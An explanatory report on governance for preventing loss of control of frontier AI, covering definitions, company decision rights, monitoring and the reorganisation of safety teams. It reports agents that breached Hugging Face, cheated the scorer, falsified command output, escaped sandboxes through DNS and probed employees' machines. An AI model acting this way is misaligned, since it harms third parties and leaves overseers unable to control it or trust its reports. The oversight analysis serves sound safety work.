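# Who is responsible for preventing loss of control of frontier AI: company safety teams, boards, auditors and regulators

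## What does responsibility for preventing loss of control consist of?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their newer models work as agents, which means that a person sets a goal and the model takes many steps by itself to reach it, including writing and running software. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down such a model. It differs from misuse, in which a model follows the instructions of someone who intends harm.

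The companies run these models themselves, so the daily work of keeping them under control falls to their staff. Boards of directors, outside evaluators, regulators and courts can check that work or punish failures, but mostly from a distance. Who was responsible for what was a largely theoretical question until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

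### What the term covers

Lawmakers and companies have not settled on one meaning. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, gives developers a way to comply with the AI Act. California followed with a law, SB 53, in September 2025. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, partly to satisfy both. The table draws on that framework, on the Code's safety chapter reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and on the text of SB 53 archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

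| | EU Code | California SB 53 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core wording | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No definition. A model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" is one route to catastrophic risk | The EU wording, plus evasion of developer or user controls, plus autonomous acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them |
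| Causes listed | Deception, power-seeking, misalignment with human intent or values, a model's reasoning about itself, copying or improving itself, resisting changes to its goals, or building other AI | None | Misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-improvement |
| Size of harm | No figure; a significant impact on the EU market | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | "Severe harm", including over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
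| Use inside the company | Whole life of the model, development included | Separate duties; "deploy" refers only to third parties | Covered "in some cases" |

The European definition depends on what people can still do. A model that its developer cannot shut down counts, even if it then does nothing. California's list of critical safety incidents, which developers must report to the state, is based mainly on damage. An escape that injures nobody and destroys little counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

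OpenAI's definition takes its core from the European one and adds phrases from the Californian text. It omits self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to goal modification from the causes, and it drops the word "cyberattack", which the Californian text lists alongside murder and theft. An autonomous hack can still fall under OpenAI's definition, but only because the model evaded someone's controls. OpenAI also grades loss-of-control risk in three tiers, most of which it calls exploratory. The tiers measure how well a model works alone and how well it escapes detection. The European text also lists tendencies, such as acting without regard to the law or colluding with other models. The difference matters because a very capable model with no inclination to evade its developer poses a different problem from a moderately capable one that tries to whenever a task gets hard.

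*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates small failures from irreversible ones, which none of the three wordings does. After a literature review that found no single meaning of "loss of control", it sets out three categories. Deviation falls short of loss of control. Bounded loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps with great difficulty. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects every country. Much of the public argument about AI risk comes from people using "loss of control" for both the bounded and strict kinds.

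### Where control can fail

Control can fail at three stages. During training and testing, the developer is still changing the model and often switches safeguards off to test its full capabilities. During internal deployment, the developer's staff and systems use the model, often before public release or without one. After public release, customers use the model through an interface that the developer limits and logs.

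Loss of control doesn't require an outside user, so a model can do damage while its developer is the only party with access to it. During that period, the developer is both the source of the risk and the only party in a position to see it coming. Misuse mostly begins after release, because a criminal or spy first needs access to the model. By then, customers, researchers and journalists can also find and report problems.

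*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how the AI systems used inside companies differ from those offered to the public. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which developers build to comply with any request. Internal models may also read the company's private code, change experimental software and launch training runs, which public chatbots cannot do. Outsiders know only what the company chooses to disclose about this internal use. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants in the United States, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data.

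Activity inside the companies has grown quickly. Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, predicted that companies would deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and found almost no governance of the practice. Some eighteen months later, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, collected figures from the companies themselves. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at a time in August 2026. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flagged perhaps one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read something like one in a million of all transcripts. How alarming this is depends on whether the monitors catch what matters, and outsiders have little means of checking that.

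Pistillo and colleagues also point to a danger specific to internal use. Agents that help to train and test the next model could pass their own faults on to it, or hide those faults from the evaluators. People at the companies still make the major decisions about whether to go ahead or stop, but agents increasingly gather, filter and summarise the evidence for those decisions.

### Five parts of responsibility

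"Responsible" can mean several things, and a company can assign one of them while leaving the others vacant. Five parts are worth keeping separate:

- Doing the safety work: building the tests, monitors and barriers, running them and reading the results.
- Owning the risk: being the named person or unit that must keep a particular risk within the accepted level, including the residual risk that remains once safeguards are in place.
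- Holding decision rights: having the formal power to approve, delay or stop training, internal deployment or release.
- Giving assurance: checking, independently of those who did the work, that the controls exist and function.
- Answering for failure: bearing the consequences when control fails, whether dismissal, a fine or a lawsuit.

Suppose a company wants to let a new model work unsupervised on its internal code overnight. A researcher tests the model and reports that in 3 of 200 runs it switched off a logging tool that was slowing it down. She is responsible only for doing this safety work. The head of infrastructure, the risk owner, decides whether 3 in 200 is tolerable. He thinks it is too many, but only the chief scientist, who has a deadline and has read a one-line summary, can postpone the launch. No auditor has checked whether the 200 runs resembled real overnight work. If the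 launch goes ahead, the researcher may never learn why her finding didn't change the decision. If the model later wrecks a customer's database, the company answers for it in court.

Everyone in this case acted more or less reasonably. The problem was how their roles connected. The risk owner could not stop the risk he was responsible for, and the decision-maker never saw the evidence.

Official documents tend to specify which legal entity is responsible for compliance and leave the rest to internal practice. OpenAI's framework assigns compliance with the Californian law to OpenAI OpCo LLC and compliance with the EU Code to OpenAI Ireland Limited. Regulators therefore know which entity to contact, but the framework doesn't establish who must act when a monitor raises an alarm on a Saturday night, which proved to be the more pressing question in July 2026.

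### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several unreleased and recent models could exploit software flaws. These models had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. The test involved tens of thousands of agents, and OpenAI intended to isolate each one from the internet and from the other agents.

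Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did, none of which any human had directed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that the test's makers had unintentionally made impossible, and they began looking for ways to cheat. Their main reason for attacking Hugging Face seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked.

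The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets. Some agents declined to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

The warnings had started weeks earlier, in late May, when a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the message board and decided that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident, repaired the service and resumed testing. The leaders handling that response did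 not know about the message board, although two groups of their colleagues had already seen it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing where it came from. Only OpenAI could see that, and it made the connection on 20 July.

OpenAI had done a good deal of the safety work well, but not where it was needed. Its monitors, which read the reasoning that models write out as they work, covered most internal coding and many training runs but not these evaluations. OpenAI found afterwards that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Ownership of the risk looks even weaker. Nobody appears to have been responsible for connecting the May sighting with the June alert, though that is an inference from OpenAI's account and the company is still reviewing how its staff responded. As for decision rights, the on-call staff in June evidently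 could have stopped the run but judged that they shouldn't. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Under the new practice, staff who receive an alert of the highest severity are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, whereas the default on 27 June was to let the run continue.

Assurance came only after the event and was partial. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, but their agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour and excluded OpenAI's own response. The account of who knew what, and when, therefore comes from OpenAI, which says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding. Answering for failure had barely begun by the end of August, when Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed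 the company.

The incident fits the European definition well, since for several days OpenAI was not directing these agents in any useful sense. Whether it fits California's definition is less clear. No one had died or been injured, so that would depend on whether the agents deceived their developer, which a lawyer could argue either way. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified command output, all of it small in scale, from agents trying to find a way past the automated scorer.

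Whether this year's rogue agents resulted from poor containment or from training, the fault lay in the developer's own work. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, gives the less alarming explanation, that the agents got out through leaky sandboxes, the isolated computers in which companies run tests (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). The sandboxes did leak, but OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded some of the probing and cheating that the agents later used. It found too that the rate at which the model compromised infrastructure in such tests could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround its public version. Better sandboxes alone would have left that behaviour in the model.

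### How large is the risk?

Informed people disagree about this risk more than is usual for an engineering question. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, put the chance of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) adds that these figures are subjective beliefs meant to convey roughly how big the problem is, not the output of a model. They refer to the strict kind of loss of control, and nothing that happened at Hugging Face comes close to it.

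Christiano's argument starts with the automation of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate this research within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. Once AI systems do the research, each improvement yields more and better researchers, and he thinks this feedback loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. Six months of it could bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade. Companies also train agents to maximize reward, which could give the agents a motive to undermine human control and cover their tracks. If developers build superintelligent systems without much better alignment, he expects people to lose control of them permanently.

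Others on the worried side are less measured. In RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award, says humanity is "losing control" and needs guardrails like those on nuclear arms. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's investigators calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last.

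LeCun, who won the same Turing Award, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He gave his reasons in Seoul in October (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said an AI takeover is science fiction because current systems are not smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software, mostly replay existing human knowledge. He also said that progress comes gradually and in many separate fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, goes further in an interview with Cerf (2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He regards superintelligence as a science-fiction term and its dominance of public debate as very harmful in itself.

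Christiano and LeCun disagree mainly about whether progress will stay gradual once AI does the research. LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is a problem for his position, because AI research consists mostly of those skills, and the agents used software skills against Hugging Face. Christiano's position also has a gap, because much of his 15% estimate depends on the feedback loop overcoming its bottlenecks, and he calls the evidence for that very uncertain.

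This disagreement affects a company's decisions because a risk owner has to compare the residual risk with some accepted level. A risk owner who shares Christiano's view would hold back training runs that one who shares LeCun's would approve.

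## Who inside an AI company decides whether a risky model is trained, used or released?

Senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide whether to train, use or release a risky model, based on evidence from their own staff. Each company describes the procedure in a safety framework, its written rules for assessing severe risks and responding when a model reaches a given level of danger. Twelve companies published such frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), and new laws increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies to account.

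The frameworks are fairly clear about release but vaguer about the months before it, when the developer trains a model and its staff start to use it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that all three included conditions for halting development. It found only an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. OpenAI's decisions are the easiest to follow because it halted training more than once in 2026.

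### OpenAI: advisers recommend and the chief executive decides

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* appears to be the one from April 2025. It sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level it must also have safeguards in place while it develops the model, whether or not it plans a release. A decision goes through four steps:

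1. Staff test the model and write two reports, one on what it can do and one on how well its safeguards work.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members are safety leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the options run from approving deployment to asking for more tests or stronger protection.
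3. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. The framework's appendix on governance defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person also decides whether to accept the residual risk.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and under the appendix the board can reverse them.

So the Safety Advisory Group can't stop a launch by itself, and the person who can stop it also answers to investors for revenue. There is a reasonable case for this, because somebody has to weigh the risk against the company's other goals, and one identifiable person is easier to hold to account than a committee. But that person has to weigh safety advice against the launch date while investors judge them largely by launches.

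OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework splits legal compliance between an American and an Irish company but leaves this procedure in place. OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The Frontier Governance Framework gives the Irish company's directors oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes, but it refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. A European official who asked the Irish directors who had accepted the risk of a particular model would therefore be led to the chief executive.

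Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model without further safeguards if the model's residual risk is above the acceptable level. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but this phrase doesn't specify who approves it.

OpenAI defines its three loss-of-control tiers as follows:

- **Tier 1:** The model reliably completes complex tasks with many steps but falls short of human experts. It deceives people only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting.
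- **Tier 2:** The model has roughly the impact of an expert on long, complex tasks. It can reliably escape detection across a variety of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
- **Tier 3:** The model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. Monitoring can no longer reliably detect, or rule out, that it is evading human control.

The framework is exploratory except for the parts about AI that improves itself, and it specifies no action for any tier, so a model could apparently reach Tier 2 without triggering a specific duty to stop. The tiers are also hard to measure, because a model that reliably escapes detection could presumably hide that ability from evaluators. OpenAI partly addresses this by treating test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and sometimes by acting as though a model has crossed a threshold when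 the company can't rule that out.

The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a different gap. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's later accounts. The safeguards for the High level apply before release, so they might never have applied to this model. A Critical finding would have required safeguards during development, but OpenAI had not yet found any model to be Critical.

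OpenAI acknowledged in August that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, was out of date for models that can hack by themselves, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. It promised a new version, but the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page did not include one. The company has instead announced its new practices in separate posts, and it isn't always clear which are binding.

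### Anthropic: from fixed conditions to published risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy creates a post that OpenAI's framework lacks, the Responsible Scaling Officer. This executive approves training and release decisions under the policy, interprets unclear wording, receives staff reports of breaches and must tell the board about serious ones. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took on the role in October 2024.

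Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, staff wrote one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and colleagues criticised both. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided together and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a survey on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's further commitment to make an "affirmative case" for models that might pursue their own goals. It would identify the most immediate risks from such models and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. This resembles a safety case, and Anthropic committed to it more than a year before OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases.

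Requiring two people to agree helps most when they want different things. Here one runs the company and the other is its chief science officer, so both have reasons to want the next model. Because the chief science officer doesn't run sales, requiring their agreement gives some protection against purely commercial pressure, but not much against scientific ambition or the wish to stay ahead.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the core of the policy with version 3.0. Earlier versions had committed the company to hold back models above a dangerous level of capability until it had matching safeguards, even if that meant stopping training. In version 3.0 that commitment is no longer unconditional and can depend on what competitors do. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also commits the company to publish a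 risk report every three to six months, describing what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. In some circumstances outside experts review a version of the report with few or no redactions.

Before this change, the approvers had to establish that a defined set of safeguards existed. Now they have to judge whether the overall risk is acceptable and defend that judgement in public. This gives them more discretion, and outsiders can see more of how they use it. The outside reviewers can criticise a report but cannot block a model.

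Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also doubted that any company could build the strongest safeguards alone, particularly security against the most capable states. Finally, it argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. Chris Painter of METR worried in Time magazine that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without any single moment that triggers an alarm.

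The argument about competitors has some merit, but every competitor can make it too. Accepting it also removes the fixed rule just when a company would be tempted to break it. OpenAI's framework has a milder clause of this kind, which lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI nevertheless halted some training in August 2026 while its rivals carried on.

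Anthropic responded that its guardrails prevent misaligned behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This claim is hard to reconcile with the hacks by its own models that it disclosed the same summer.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses alert thresholds, which are test results indicating that a model is getting close to a dangerous capability. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a response plan. Under the 2025 rule quoted in the LessWrong survey, that plan is approved by "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council.

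Because the published text uses "such as" and "and/or", an outsider can't tell which council has the last word, whether one can overrule another, or whether a single approval is enough. The company may well have a clear order of authority internally. In 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council, while the chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, so at least one of the councils included someone whose main job was to run the business.

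In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews, which it already required before public launches, to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The extension is narrow, but it covers the most worrying internal models, since a company would probably let them work on its own code and training runs.

The frameworks of the other three companies, also from 2025, give less detail about who decides. At Meta, research and product teams assess the remaining risk with reviewers from several disciplines, and a leadership team then approves the release or asks for more work. Meta's framework provides for stopping development at its highest risk level, but it focuses on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, not on loss of control. Microsoft gives the final decision to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme,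 or to their delegates. These officers are less directly responsible for sales targets than a chief executive, but they still work for one.

xAI promised to designate a risk owner for each identified risk, which few of its competitors did so explicitly. Its test for loss of control was much weaker. It measured how often a model lies under pressure, and the company set itself the limit of less than half the time.

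| Framework | Who supplies evidence and advice | Who decides | Who can overrule or must be told | Does it cover training and internal use? | Does the decider answer for revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Testing staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board can reverse the decision | Development at the Critical level; otherwise mainly release | Yes |
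| OpenAI, guidelines for training (September 2026) | Training team, plus a colleague who writes a dissent | Research head or vice-president, head of safety and chief scientist, each with a veto | The board committee and auditors can see the case | Training | Not directly, but two of the three lead research |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025, revised February 2026) | Staff reports and internal critics; since 2026, outside reviewers in some cases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 text) | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust told | Yes, but with no unconditional promise to stop since 2026 | Chief executive yes; the officer leads science |
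| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Staff who test models and draft the response plan | One or more of three councils | Order of authority unclear | Large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research | Partly; an operating executive co-chaired one council |
| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams with other reviewers | A leadership team | Not specified | Development at the highest risk level | Probably |
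| Microsoft (2025) | Staff assessments and a recommendation | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Not specified | Tests begin in training; the approval is for release | Not directly |
| xAI (2025) | Risk owners | Not specified | Authorities, if a threat is imminent | Mainly release | Unclear |

### OpenAI's pauses, July to October 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's first pause, which came immediately after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused frontier models in every run in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item.

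On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model not involved in the July attack. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

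On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a broader pause, in which it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model improves through trial, error and reward. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

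The written rule behind the August measures was about hacking ability. The Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development once a model reached the Critical level for cyber capability, and OpenAI chose to treat Astra as if it had. OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and has since released the model. The company gave the Hugging Face incident as a second reason for urgency, but told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to it. The three loss-of-control tiers played no visible part in these decisions. If Astra had been equally inclined to escape but a little worse at hacking, it isn't clear that any published threshold would have required OpenAI to stop.

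It is not publicly known who ordered the pause. OpenAI's August announcement uses "we" throughout. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, explained the pause to reporters, so research leaders were at least prepared to defend it. The announcement doesn't say whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the pause, anyone opposed it, or the board committee heard about it beforehand.

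The conditions for starting again were clearer for security than for the model's behaviour. Each piece of research had to move to an environment that met the new standard, with the strictest requirements for Astra and for anything related to hacking. Research on safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) moved first. OpenAI said that before the largest run it would train and test on a smaller scale, check that the safeguards worked and collect more evidence of alignment. It did not say how much evidence would be enough or, as eWeek noted, give a date for resuming.

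OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier release, use tools. The August announcement made the safety, security and research teams jointly responsible for applying the 30-minute rule on alarms described earlier. This gives safety staff the power to stop work, but only temporarily and in an emergency. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. That is less than the "fifth of an advanced computing cluster" in eWeek's account, since a cluster also does other work, but the company's leaders still have to keep approving it.

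These arrangements were tested again on 20 September, when an agent training on a search task found a way out through the system that translates internet names into addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the work. It seems this should have counted as a highest-priority alert, because the new barriers were meant to keep models in training off the internet. If it did, the teams took about five times as long as the August rule allowed.

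OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It investigated the cause and added two independent layers of blocking. The public learned of a halt to training around 28 September, when OpenAI announced it on the same day as new training guidelines, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026).

### What OpenAI now asks for before training and release

The guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would require a company to write structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls that an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that engineers can't fully predict.

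*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure in detail. The team that wants to train a model has to write a case explaining how training will discourage bad behaviour and how the company will contain and monitor the model. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, to which the training team has to reply. Finally, senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

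This differs a good deal from the Preparedness Framework, under which safety staff advise and one person decides, because individual vetoes let the head of safety stop a run that both research leaders want. The guidelines also make the research leaders answerable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and include both in their performance reviews. In the five-part breakdown of responsibility set out earlier, the person who wants the run becomes its risk owner. That seems right to the extent that performance reviews penalize a bad safety case as much as a late model, but nobody outside the company can check whether they do.

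In practice, the safety veto may rest on one person, because two of the three named reviewers lead the research that the run is supposed to advance. That person's job depends on the chief executive, and the reports on the guidelines don't explain whether the chief executive can override a veto. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the guidelines, though according to 凤凰网 it was already applying them and expected to keep adjusting them.

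One provision goes further than the August rule on alarms by stopping training automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This would not have helped on 20 September, when somebody was looking at the problem within minutes and the delay came afterwards. For that case, the guidelines call for a plan, prepared in advance, to pause all affected training when a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the safety case.

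OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Models at this stage haven't finished their safety training, and researchers sometimes run them in far larger groups than any customer would, in one case using 10,000 agents together on a mathematical problem.

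When OpenAI deploys a model internally, it removes most of the containment. The model can reach the internet, staff Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as a large change in risk. Before internal deployment, staff test the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of real work with Codex, the company's coding agent, to see how the new model would have behaved.

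Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models and reviews the alerts from internal use. If the evidence is insufficient at any stage, the company can stop training or hold back the release.

How strict such a review is depends on what the reviewers will tolerate, as OpenAI's account of returning one long-running model to internal use suggests. Staff replayed a few situations where the model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitors caught considerably more than before, and staff judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model logged into other live machines in its user's area and tried and failed to get into other employees' machines, for no good reason. That may have been harmless in context, but another reviewer could easily have called it an attempted break-in and kept the model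 out of use.

OpenAI's Control Room, a central system introduced on 9 November, cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. On 20 September, the people involved took more than 250 times as long to get from first looking at the alert to stopping the work. Most of the time that could still be saved is in deciding whether to stop, which faster switches would do little to shorten.

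The Safety Advisory Group may look at the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. Any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and the group settles disagreements about whether to do so, which is the one decision it makes itself. 日本時事新聞's reporting on the November document doesn't specify who signs each review, what score a model needs or when the group must be involved. For the return to training on 1 October, OpenAI has described the repairs, but not whether anyone wrote a safety case or a dissenting report for the runs that resumed, or which executives approved them.

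A dissenting report is useful only if its author feels free to write it. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme. In a letter to the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee, published as *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), they wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They deny leaking information and say they followed the company's norms at the time. This is one side of a disputed story, but the next employee whom OpenAI asks to argue in writing against a training run will probably have read the letter.

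## What happens to the responsibility when a safety team is dissolved or reorganised?

OpenAI's safety documents assign work to particular teams and posts, and the company has often changed both. It dissolved three teams with safety-related duties between May 2024 and early 2026. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded Preparedness, the team that tested its models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. In most of these cases the staff and much of the work moved to other teams, but some duties were no longer assigned to anyone in particular.

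### The three teams that OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher, led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power that the company had secured by then, for use over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism.

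Leike wrote as he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received what OpenAI had promised, which was a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. That was a fixed amount, so it became a smaller share of the total each time the company bought more chips. Outsiders had no running record to check the pledge against, and after the team was dissolved, nobody was responsible for asking for the rest.

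Alignment research continued under John Schulman, another co-founder. In August 2024 he left for Anthropic, a competitor that Leike had already joined. OpenAI had then lost three leaders of this work in under three months.

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Its head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, partly because of limits on what he could publish. OpenAI then disbanded the team, and other departments absorbed it. When he left, Brundage wrote that no frontier developer, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI. Reassigning the job of telling the whole company that it isn't ready is much harder than moving a biological test to another group of biologists.

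OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is a weaker example than the other two because its job was not to keep models under control. OpenAI created it in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, and disbanded it in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its seven members moved to other teams, and their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". He had left the company by August.

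### The dispute over Preparedness

Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023 to evaluate models for catastrophic risks before the public could use them. In July 2024 OpenAI reassigned him to research on reasoning. The company called this a "bigger role", but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new role looked less prominent.

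Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, while Tejal Patwardhan ran the team day to day. Candela stepped down in March 2025 and became, in his own words, an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that OpenAI had consolidated all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. In December 2025 the company advertised for a new head of preparedness, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Scandinaro moved to other work about five months later.

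The team had three heads in under three years, and none stayed much longer than eight or nine months. For about ten months between Candela and Scandinaro, it had no publicly known head. Somebody may have led it during that time, but a regulator or journalist would not have known whom to ask.

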